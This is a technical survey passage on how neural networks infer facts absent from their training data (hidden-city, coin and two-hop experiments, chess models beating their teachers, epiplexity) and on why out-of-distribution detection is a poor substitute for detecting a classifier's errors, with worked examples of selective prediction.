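In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short questions and answers about the distance or compass direction between one of these hidden cities and a known city. One example gave the distance from Santiago to City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres. No example named a hidden city or mentioned its country or food. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so the model could not simply copy a nearby city's location. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result, so the figures would not match any the model had memorised.

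Distances from a few known places are enough to locate a point on the globe, and averaging over many distances largely cancels their random errors. With 500 known cities for each hidden one, a careful calculation could locate the hidden city to within about 10 kilometres. The fine-tuned models extracted less information about location than the distances contained. Their predicted distances from the hidden cities to new faraway cities were off by 283 kilometres on average, though some of this error may come from misplacing the faraway cities.

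The fine-tuning covered only distances and directions, so questions about a city's name or food were out-of-distribution. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned copies. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right option a probability of 57%. To rule out that the models were just naming famous cities, the researchers measured how often they answered "Paris" for each label, and found that they did so more often for the label that stood for Paris.

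When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the model did no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned models therefore probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and inferring the cities from them when asked.

The researchers made the task easier by telling the models that the labels stood for real cities and by using only large, famous cities. They added the second restriction after trials in which the hidden city was Ankara and the models answered "Istanbul", even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. For an arbitrary place, 56% is therefore probably too high.

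In a second task, the models trained on inputs and outputs of 19 functions, such as x + 14, each with a meaningless name. They could write correct definitions of most of the simple ones and work out the input from the output, although the training examples only went from input to output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse does not apply because the model can already invert arithmetic.

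A third task shows that the models can pool evidence from many examples. Each example gave the result of one flip of a coin that landed on its favoured side either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips. When asked directly, every model rated 80% as more likely, but those trained on the 80% coin gave it a higher probability than the others did. By comparing these probabilities, the researchers correctly identified which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models had trained on.

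Treutlein and colleagues did the study because they worried that developers might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training text but leave enough hints for a model to infer it. They thought the models of 2024 were too unreliable to infer complicated facts this way.

### Facts that models know but fail to combine

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour in ways that no training example describes. Models that Betley and colleagues trained to make risky choices could sometimes report that they were risky, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). In another of their experiments, described in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act in general as if it came from the nineteenth century. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025),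 GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then infer which of them had produced a sample text. It succeeded for only some of the behaviours tested, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability.

Such inferences can be wrong. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue from tests on five language models that the same mechanism produces both correct deductions and hallucinations. The model learns to associate two concepts and extends the association to new cases, which gives right answers if the concepts are causally related and hallucinations if they are not.

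The clearest failure rates come from two-hop questions like the one about Taylor Swift, where a model needs the answer to one question to look up the answer to another. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, so the combined answer could not have been in the training text. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was real and came from their original training.

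Larger models do better at combining real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) asked models questions that require combining two facts (two-hop) or three (three-hop), and required them to answer without writing out any steps. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Newer models have since replaced both.

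*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can combine facts they already know. It built questions from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and used a chain only if the model could answer a question about each fact in it. With written reasoning switched off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37–64% of the two-fact questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more facts. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with irrelevant ones, the same models correctly answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of the three-fact questions. So the models can follow a short chain, but much less reliably when the facts are only in their weights.

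*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which the process broke down partway through the network. The early layers retrieved the linking fact, such as the year 1989, but the later layers often did not use it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested networks on questions whose linking entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed networks that run their layers twice and pass the linking entity to the second run as if it were a written word. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained only on the answers. When they were trained on every word, as language models are, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the networks could still recall both facts.

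More data and larger networks have helped only slowly. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Every model could correctly state a person's birth year at least 99.1% of the time. On the simplest two-hop version of the question, only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

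### A chess model that outplays its teachers

A network can also outperform the people who produced its data. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues trained networks of 50 million weights to predict the next character in written records of chess games from Lichess, a free online server. The networks received no rules, pictures of the board or player ratings. Three networks trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively.

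The researchers rated each network from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. A player rated 1500 can expect to win more than 90% of the points against one rated 1000.

They played this well only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a network chooses among its options. If the network gives move m the probability p(m), then at temperature τ it plays the move with probability

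p(m)^(1/τ) / Σ p(m′)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all moves m′. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As τ approaches 0, the network almost always plays the move it considers most likely.

Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the other 60% divide equally among six different mistakes. A network that imitates them perfectly assigns a probability of 40% to the best move and 10% to each mistake. At a sampling temperature of τ = 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as often as the players do. At τ = 0.5 the figure is 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%, and at τ = 0.1 it is over 99.9%. Lowering τ works like a vote among the players, in which the best move wins because it is the most common choice and the mistakes differ from player to player.

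Lowering the temperature removes individual errors but reinforces shared ones. By the same arithmetic, if the 60% all make the same mistake, the network plays the best move 40% of the time at τ = 1, but only 31% of the time at τ = 0.5 and almost never at very low temperatures.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a network that imitates its data perfectly cannot beat the best contributor when sampling at temperature τ = 1, if every contributor supplies an equal share of the moves in every position. Its expected result is then the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best contributor's. A low temperature lets the network beat the best contributor exactly when always choosing the most common move would. This can happen when the data come from a single expert who makes random slips, or from several experts who are each good at different kinds of position.

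Real chess games do not fit these assumptions well. After about 15 moves most positions are unique, so there are no other players' moves to count, and the network has to generalize from similar positions. The method still worked for the network trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often lose through one blunder, so avoiding a few can change the result of a game.

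The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. The researchers suspect that the players' choices varied too little, and found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. But stronger players also agree more often on good moves, so this does not show that they shared the same mistakes. The researchers also say that their results give no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

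DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero started with the rules and no human games to imitate. It trained on games it played against itself and reached superhuman strength. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules and the training algorithm are both short, yet the trained network contains megabytes of information about how to play well.

### What information theory rules out

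These results seem to conflict with the principle that a network cannot contain more information than its data. The usual justification for the principle is the data processing inequality. It uses mutual information, I(A; B), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about A when one learns B. Let U be some fact about the world, S the training data and W the network's weights. If U can influence W only through S, then

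I(U; W) ≤ I(U; S).

Training cannot give the weights more information about U than the data contained. The random initial weights don't change this, because they are unrelated to U. But S has to include all the data that shaped the weights. For the hidden cities, S includes GPT-3.5's original training text as well as the distances, because the distances alone would not supply the name "Paris".

If birthdays are unrelated to each other, the inequality rules out recovering one that never appeared in the data, because the data contain no information about it. It also rules out any method that could tell the 70% coin from the 80% coin with 90% reliability from ten flips. It does not rule out naming the hidden cities. There are 120 ways to match five cities to five labels, or 6.9 bits of uncertainty, and the data as a whole contain enough information to remove all of it, even though no single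 example does. A chess model can also beat every player in its data without violating the inequality, because the inequality compares the network with the data as a whole.

A second theorem concerns the gap between a network's errors on its training set and on new inputs. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove that for n independent training examples

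| expected test loss − expected training loss | ≤ √( 2σ² · I(S; W) / n ).

The loss measures how bad an answer is, and σ limits how widely the loss varies. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, σ can be ½, and the right-hand side becomes √(I(S; W)/2n), with the information measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). This gives almost the same values as the earlier compression bound, because a network that compresses to b bits cannot hold more than b bits about its training set. The bound again gives no guarantee for a network that has fitted random labels.

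Xu and Raginsky describe this as confirming the intuition that an algorithm overfits less if it extracts less information from its dataset. I(S; W) measures what the weights reveal about the particular examples in the training set. The theorem limits only the gap between training and test error, so learning little does not make a network good. With ten classes, a network that ignores its data has no gap, but it is wrong 90% of the time on both sets.

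The converse of the theorem is false. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) notes that a network can store much of its training set and still generalise well. Storing Feldman's rare images, for example, can improve accuracy on similar new images. The paper also points out that the bound becomes infinite or trivial when training involves no randomness, because different training sets then usually lead to different weights, so the weights can identify the whole training set. For error rates, the bound is below 100 percentage points only if the weights hold less than about 2.9 bits per training example. The bound also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not apply to a question about food in City 50337.

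### Information for an observer with limited computation

Both theorems use Claude Shannon's definition of information, which ignores the work needed to extract it. Two large primes are easy to multiply but can be infeasible to recover from their product. By Shannon's definition, though, anyone who has the product has no uncertainty about the primes. Similarly, a theorem follows with certainty from its axioms, so it adds zero bits of information to them.

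Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, has the same limitation. A short program can search through every possible proof from a set of axioms until it finds one for a given statement, so the proof counts as adding almost no information to the statement. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified a proof that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. The proof established what earlier texts had stated only as a conjecture, but by both definitions it adds almost no information.

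Finzi and colleagues propose a definition for observers with limited computation. Consider every program P that can calculate the probability of the data X within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (expected bits needed to encode X using P).

For the chosen program, the first part is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The second part is the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random to that observer. Random labels have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

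By this measure, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a k-bit seed into a longer string of n bits. The string has at most k bits of Shannon entropy. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, the string has almost n bits of time-bounded entropy for an observer with a practical amount of computation. It still has almost no epiplexity, because it contains no structure that such an observer could learn.

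Researchers used cellular automata to show that computation can also create learnable structure. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to take the starting row and predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
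|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches the best possible prediction | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

The starting row completely determines the final row under all three rules, so the final row adds no information in Shannon's sense. The three programs are also about equally short, so only the definition with a time limit distinguishes the rules.

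A network with limited computation may even need to learn a description of its data that is more complicated than the process that produced the data. Rule 54 creates patterns that move and collide. A network that cannot simulate all 48 steps can still improve its predictions by learning how these patterns behave, although the rule contains no description of them. In a related experiment, a network that could work through the intermediate steps suddenly improved once it had enough computation, and its estimated epiplexity dropped, probably because it had learned the simple rule.

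The order of the data matters too, as it did for the invented biographies. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position written first. The two versions contain the same information by Shannon's definition. Putting the final position first made the games harder to predict but resulted in higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models trained on this version were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead and about as good at chess puzzles.

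Epiplexity is still hard to measure. Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it from the training of neural networks, and one of their two methods typically gives values several times larger than the other. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both methods take too much computation to use directly as a training signal. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that epiplexity counts how much structure a model has learned, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task. An earlier measure, predictive V-information, also depends on the observer and lets computation create information, according to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026).

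### Whether the answers were already in the data

By Shannon's definition of information, everything these networks learned was implicit in their data, and by Kolmogorov's this is true up to the length of a short program. The distances determined the hidden city, the weak players' games showed which moves most of them agreed on, and the rules of chess determine the best move in every position. But both definitions assume an observer with unlimited computation, so they also imply that the rules of chess already contain perfect play and that a set of axioms already contains every theorem anyone will ever prove from it.

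The objection fails for an observer with limited computation, who may not have access to what is implicit in the data until something computes it. It also fails under the behavioural definition of knowledge, which requires the network to answer correctly. By that standard, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models often knew which city a label stood for, although no training example stated this. A model that can give Taylor Swift's birth year and the 1989 prizewinner, but cannot say who won the prize in the year she was born, does not know the answer, even though its training data imply it.

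## A simulated perfect detector of unfamiliar images

Networks make errors on some inputs from their training distribution and answer some inputs from outside it correctly. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs will therefore miss some errors and discard some right answers. Guérin and colleagues measured how often this happens with images. They knew which dataset each test image came from, so they could calculate what a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would achieve.

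### Two ideal monitors

Suppose a monitor outputs 1 to reject an input and 0 to accept it. D_f is the model scope of the network f, the set of inputs on which it is right, and D_ID is the set of in-distribution inputs. The perfect error monitor is

m_f*(x) = 0 if x is in D_f, and 1 otherwise,

and the perfect OOD monitor is

m*(x) = 0 if x is in D_ID, and 1 otherwise.

Only D_ID contains the in-distribution inputs that the model gets wrong, and only D_f contains the unfamiliar inputs that it gets right. When every OOD input belongs to a new class, the model gets none of them right, so the two sets differ only in the in-distribution errors.

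Guérin and colleagues point out that OOD detection and error detection use the same techniques. In both fields, researchers fit a monitor to the training set, usually with the network's internal features, and use it to reject inputs. The fields differ in what they count as a success, so anyone with labelled test images can evaluate the same monitor by both standards.

### Twenty-seven sets of unfamiliar images

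Guérin and colleagues used the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) as the in-distribution images. They paired each collection with nine OOD sets.

| Kind of OOD set | The three sets of each kind |
|---|---|
| New classes | Images from three other collections with no classes in common |
| Changed images | The same images brightened by a factor of 3, blurred or pixelated |
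| Adversarial attacks | The same images altered by FGSM, PGD or DeepFool |

FGSM moves every pixel a small, fixed distance in the direction that increases the network's loss, and PGD does this repeatedly in smaller steps. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label.

For each collection the researchers used two pre-trained convolutional networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, which made 54 combinations of network and OOD set. They tested six monitors:

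- Maximum softmax probability.
- Energy, the logarithm of the sum of e^z over the network's raw class numbers z.
- Each of these two scores combined with ReAct, which caps the largest internal values before the network computes its answer.
- Mahalanobis distance.
- Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the training examples' features and rejects any input that falls outside them.

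Outside-the-Box needs no threshold. For the other five, the researchers used the threshold with the best F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

### Errors that a perfect OOD detector accepts

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD monitor by rejecting every image from the OOD set and accepting every ordinary test image. Its recall and precision for OOD detection are both 1. They then counted how many of the network's errors the monitor had rejected.

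The OOD monitor did best on new classes, but even there its median recall of errors over 18 combinations was below 0.93, so in at least half of the combinations it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Its recall was lower for changed images and adversarial attacks. Its precision was always 1 for new classes but considerably lower for the other two kinds, because the networks still labelled many of the altered images correctly.

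These results follow from three numbers. Let π be the share of images that are OOD, e the network's error rate on in-distribution images, and a its error rate on OOD images. A perfect OOD monitor rejects all the OOD images and nothing else, so

recall = πa / (πa + (1 − π)e)

precision = a.

The value of a is 1 for new classes. It is smaller for changed images, which lowers both figures. The table shows the formulas applied to an equal mix of brightened and unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. The ResNet's accuracy on the unaltered photographs was 0.937.

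| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy | Recall of errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

At a brightness factor of 2, a perfect detector of brightened images misses a quarter of the network's errors, and the network correctly labels four out of five of the images that the detector rejects.

Precision also depends on the network. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, independently proposed grading monitors by whether they reject what the deployed network gets wrong. In their tests on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles, such as drawings and sculptures, a standard ResNet-50 labelled 36.2% of the images correctly. The largest CLIP model they tested, which was trained on images with captions, labelled 87.7% correctly. A monitor that rejected all of ImageNet-R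 would therefore have a precision of about 64% with the ResNet-50 and 12% with CLIP.

Grading a monitor by OOD detection can even make it look worse because the classifier is better. Averly and Chao set the threshold on the maximum softmax probability to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. The monitor then accepted 72% of ImageNet-R images with the ResNet-50 and 96% with CLIP. With CLIP, the score is useless as an OOD detector, but most of the images it accepted were labeled correctly. ImageNet-R may not be unfamiliar to CLIP, whose robustness comes largely from its diverse training data, as Averly and Chao acknowledge. If so, the usual practice of calling ImageNet-R out-of-distribution is wrong for CLIP, and a researcher who did not know what CLIP was trained on could not tell.

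### How recall depends on the share of unfamiliar images

The recall of 0.93 for perfect OOD detection depends on how many OOD images the researchers put in the test. If the classifier with 93.7% accuracy (e = 0.063) is given 10,000 images, half of them from new classes, it gets all 5,000 new-class images wrong and about 315 of the 5,000 ordinary ones. The perfect OOD monitor catches 5,000 of the 5,315 errors, or 94%.

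Now suppose that only 100 of 10,000 images come from a new class. The classifier gets all 100 wrong, along with about 624 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. The same perfect monitor catches only the 100 errors on new-class images, or about 14% of the roughly 724 errors.

| Share of images from new classes | Errors caught by a perfect OOD monitor |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

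For this classifier, new-class images must make up about 6% of the stream to cause half of the errors, and about 36% to cause nine-tenths. The OOD monitor would catch a larger share of the errors if the classifier were more accurate. If e were 1%, the monitor would catch about half of the errors when one image in a hundred came from a new class.

A less accurate classifier lowers the recall of a perfect OOD monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports network test accuracies of 92–93% on CIFAR-10, 88–89% on SVHN and 73% on CIFAR-100. With equal numbers of ordinary and new-class images, the formula gives a recall of about 0.93 for CIFAR-10, 0.90 for SVHN and 0.79 for CIFAR-100. A perfect monitor would therefore miss about a fifth of the errors on CIFAR-100, the hardest of the three collections.

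An engineer usually does not know the share of OOD inputs in advance. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, treat it as outside the engineer's control, and *SCOD* (2024) adds that it often changes over time. Recall measured in a test may therefore be a poor guide to recall in use, unless the researchers also report separate error rates for ordinary and OOD inputs. An engineer can use those rates to calculate recall for any share of OOD inputs.

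### Monitors ranked by both tests

No perfect OOD detector exists, and researchers mostly use OOD tests to choose among imperfect ones. Guérin and colleagues therefore compared each pair of their six monitors across all 54 combinations, once on OOD detection and once on error detection. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method consistently beats another.

Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall in error detection but not in OOD detection. Adding ReAct to the softmax and energy scores also had a clearer benefit in error detection. An engineer who picked a monitor by its OOD results could therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors. The tests show which differences were consistent but don't measure how many more errors the better monitor would catch.

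The ranking also assumes a well-chosen threshold. Dang and colleagues tested this assumption with four of the monitors, using the same collections and the same nine kinds of OOD set, and scored the monitors on error detection. Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on examples of the change or attack that the monitor would face. Performance fell without such examples, and adding a mixture of other changes and attacks to the tuning data did not make up for their absence. In that situation, the researchers recommend tuning on in-distribution images alone. Error detection is the right goal, rather than OOD detection, but a monitor still needs a threshold for errors that nobody has anticipated.

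### Leaving misclassified images out of the monitor's training data

The two goals also call for different training data. A monitor meant to recognise the training distribution can use all the training images as examples of what to accept, but one meant to recognise right answers should use only those the network classifies correctly. The CIFAR-10 ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and when Guérin and colleagues plotted the network's features in two dimensions, these images mostly lay far from the others in their class.

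Outside-the-Box is very sensitive to a few outliers, since one distant image can stretch a box over a large region where the network has not been shown to be right. The researchers fitted a simple version of the monitor with and without the misclassified images. Excluding them raised the average recall of errors across the 54 combinations from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimal places, although the statistical test detected a slight loss.

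The gain is consistent and takes little extra work, but it is small because a network gets few training images wrong. The rare and mislabelled images that a network has memorised count as correct, so this method keeps them, even if the network would fail on similar new images. Guérin and colleagues tested only Outside-the-Box, and monitors that average over many training images should be less sensitive to 127 outliers.

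### Evidence that error rises with distance from the training data

The best argument for OOD detection as a substitute is that networks make more errors on unfamiliar inputs. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu et al., 2021) develops this idea into a bound on a network's error near a given input.

A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a single linear function in each, like the straight segments of the networks fitted to a parabola. If a region contained many training images, their error rate would be a good estimate of the network's error there. In a deep network, however, most new images fall in regions with no training images at all. Ji and colleagues therefore borrow evidence from other regions and give more weight to close ones, where two regions are close if nearly the same ReLU units are switched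 on in both. For region i, the bound is

R(i) + (1/P(i)) · √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ).

R(i) is the weighted training error around the region, P(i) is the density of training images around it, N is the number of training images, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Halving the density doubles the second term. The bound is therefore low where the network has been right on many nearby training images.

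Ji and colleagues tested the bound on two kinds of convolutional network, VGG16 and ResNet-50, using only the last layer of ReLU units to keep the calculation manageable. They discarded test images whose bound was above a threshold. On CIFAR-100, the networks' accuracy was 70% and 73% on all test images, and about 90% on the remaining images. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 91–92% to 98–99%. The higher figures are averages over all thresholds, including some that discard almost everything, so accuracy at a practical threshold could be quite different.

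They also measured how well the bound and several other scores separated the networks' wrong answers from their right ones on in-distribution test images. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, VGG16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local error bound | 0.907 | 0.889 | 0.864 | 0.827 |
| Entropy of the softmax probabilities | 0.914 | 0.890 | 0.856 | 0.859 |
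| Distance to the nearest cluster of features | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| Distance to the nearest class | 0.669 | 0.471 | 0.739 | 0.476 |
| Density model | 0.520 | 0.577 | 0.622 | 0.630 |

Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. It does not compare the image with the training data, yet it detected errors about as well as the bound. When it replaced the bound as the filter, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 90% and 92%. So density near an input indicates reliability, but these results do not show that it adds much information beyond the network's own probabilities.

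The density model estimates how likely an image is under the training distribution, so it is the closest of these scores to a literal OOD monitor. It was also close to chance at finding errors, but it was a poor OOD detector too. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, its AUROC was 0.084, which means it nearly always rated the house numbers as more familiar. Its failure to find errors may therefore be due more to this model than to density itself.

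The bound works better partly because it measures closeness inside the network whose errors it predicts. A different network would switch on different units and produce a different bound for the same image. Ji and colleagues also chose the bound's settings by how well it separated right from wrong answers on validation images. The bound is therefore an error monitor that uses distance, and its success does not support judging monitors by whether they recognise the training distribution.

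Studies in other fields find the same average trend. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) reports that models of materials make larger errors, and give less accurate error bars, as test data move away from the training data. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) warns that measures of distance from the training data track accuracy only on average, so a model can make a larger error on an input close to the training data than on a distant one. It also finds that measures that use information from the model work better than those that use only the input.

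### New classes, and detectors that make useful mistakes

The second argument for the substitute is that a monitor catches an error whenever it rejects an image from a new class. This argument applies only if the test images really are from new classes. *In or Out?* (2023) describes a manual check of 400 random images from each of several sets that researchers commonly treat as unfamiliar to ImageNet classifiers. In Places and Species, more than half of the checked images contained an object from an ImageNet class.

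Real monitors also miss many new-class images, especially those that resemble the training classes. When Ji and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network images from CIFAR-100, the bound tended to be lower, meaning more reliable, for mammals and vehicles, which look most like the CIFAR-10 classes, even though the network could not classify any of them correctly. Resemblance can also help detection. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied hard-to-detect artefacts in images and found that detectors usually caught them more easily when their colour matched the part of the image that the classifier relied on, although one might expect a contrasting colour to stand out more.

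A third argument is that imperfect OOD detectors have an advantage over the perfect one. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) notes that standard detectors tend to reject in-distribution images that the network misclassifies. In the earlier stream with one new-class image in a hundred, suppose a monitor rejects 80 of the 100 new-class images, half of the 624 in-distribution errors, and 5% of the right answers. It would catch 392 of the 724 errors, or 54%, compared with 14% for the perfect OOD monitor, but it would also discard about 464 right answers.

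This argument justifies using many of the existing monitors, and Guérin and colleagues accept that most OOD methods can serve as error monitors without modification. The OOD test is still flawed, because it counts each of those 312 rejected in-distribution errors as a false alarm. A researcher who improves a monitor's OOD score by removing such false alarms makes the monitor worse at catching errors.

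Two studies found this. Xia and Bouganis compared the energy score with the maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with photographs of plants as the OOD set. Energy was better at OOD detection because it scored misclassified in-distribution images more like correctly classified ones. It separated the plant images from correctly classified images no better than the softmax score did. They also found that the ranking of methods changed with the share of OOD images.

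William Yang (not the Yang of the 2021 survey), Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine scores on 13 ImageNet networks in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023). Their 31,807 test images came from 637 new classes, chosen so that people would not confuse them with ImageNet classes. For detecting new classes, the maximum logit, which is the largest raw class number, had an average AUROC of 0.805, against 0.798 for the maximum softmax probability. For detecting errors, the maximum logit had 0.841 and the maximum softmax probability had 0.869. The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically. The difference came from the ordinary ImageNet images, where the maximum logit gave higher scores to those the network had misclassified.

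Yang and colleagues cite Guérin and colleagues among several groups who found that no modern OOD detector catches errors better than the maximum softmax probability. Guérin and colleagues reported a weaker result, since ReAct improved on the plain softmax score in their tests. But the central finding, that results on OOD detection do not carry over to error detection, has held up with larger images, more classes and other networks.

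Later work on monitoring has adopted the distinction. *TrustLoRA* (2025) says that OOD detection accepts misclassified images from known classes, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of aircraft landing, calls OOD detection a rough proxy for errors at best. Yang and colleagues still think detecting new classes is worth studying for its own sake, because a system that keeps learning must recognise new kinds of object to collect examples of them.

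## Confidence scores compared on catching a classifier's errors

Most comparisons of error monitors start with the maximum softmax probability. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) traces its use as a confidence score to papers from 1995 and 2000. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016 and tested it separately on finding errors and on finding out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Some of their results for errors are below.

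| Task | Error rate | AUROC for errors | Average probability given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |
| Parts of speech in news articles | 3.7% | 0.96 | 71% |

The wrong answers had high probabilities, but the right answers usually had higher ones, so the score could still rank them, with an AUROC of 0.93. A monitor using the score would still have been imprecise, because errors were rare on CIFAR-10. Its precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was about 0.43, compared with 0.05 for rejecting images at random. This means that more than half of the answers a typical monitor rejected would have been right.

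The same score could do well on one task and badly on the other. For the network that labelled parts of speech, the score had an AUROC of 0.96 for detecting errors on news articles, but only 0.61 for telling words in weblogs from words in the news. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text.

Research on the two tasks then separated. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) write that each task has its own research community, benchmarks and algorithms, and that the communities still mostly treat the tasks as independent.

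### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains or refers the input to a person. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), for example, counts abstentions as referrals to a radiologist, not as correct diagnoses. Raising the threshold lets fewer errors through but leaves fewer answers to use. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

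Suppose a classifier gives ten answers, three of them wrong. The table lists the answers from most to least confident and shows the result of lowering the confidence threshold far enough to accept each one.

| Answers accepted | Confidence of the newest one | Newest answer | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | Right | 0 | 0% |
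| 4 | 0.95 | Wrong | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.91 | Right | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.88 | Right | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.80 | Right | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.72 | Right | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.61 | Wrong | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.45 | Wrong | 3 | 30% |

A threshold of 0.7 removes two of the three errors and keeps every correct answer. Removing the third error requires a threshold above 0.95, which leaves only three answers.

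Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, which is 0.141 here. A lower AURC is better. If the three errors had the three lowest scores, the AURC would be 0.065, the lowest possible for a classifier with this error rate. The excess, 0.076, measures how far the score falls short of a perfect ranking.

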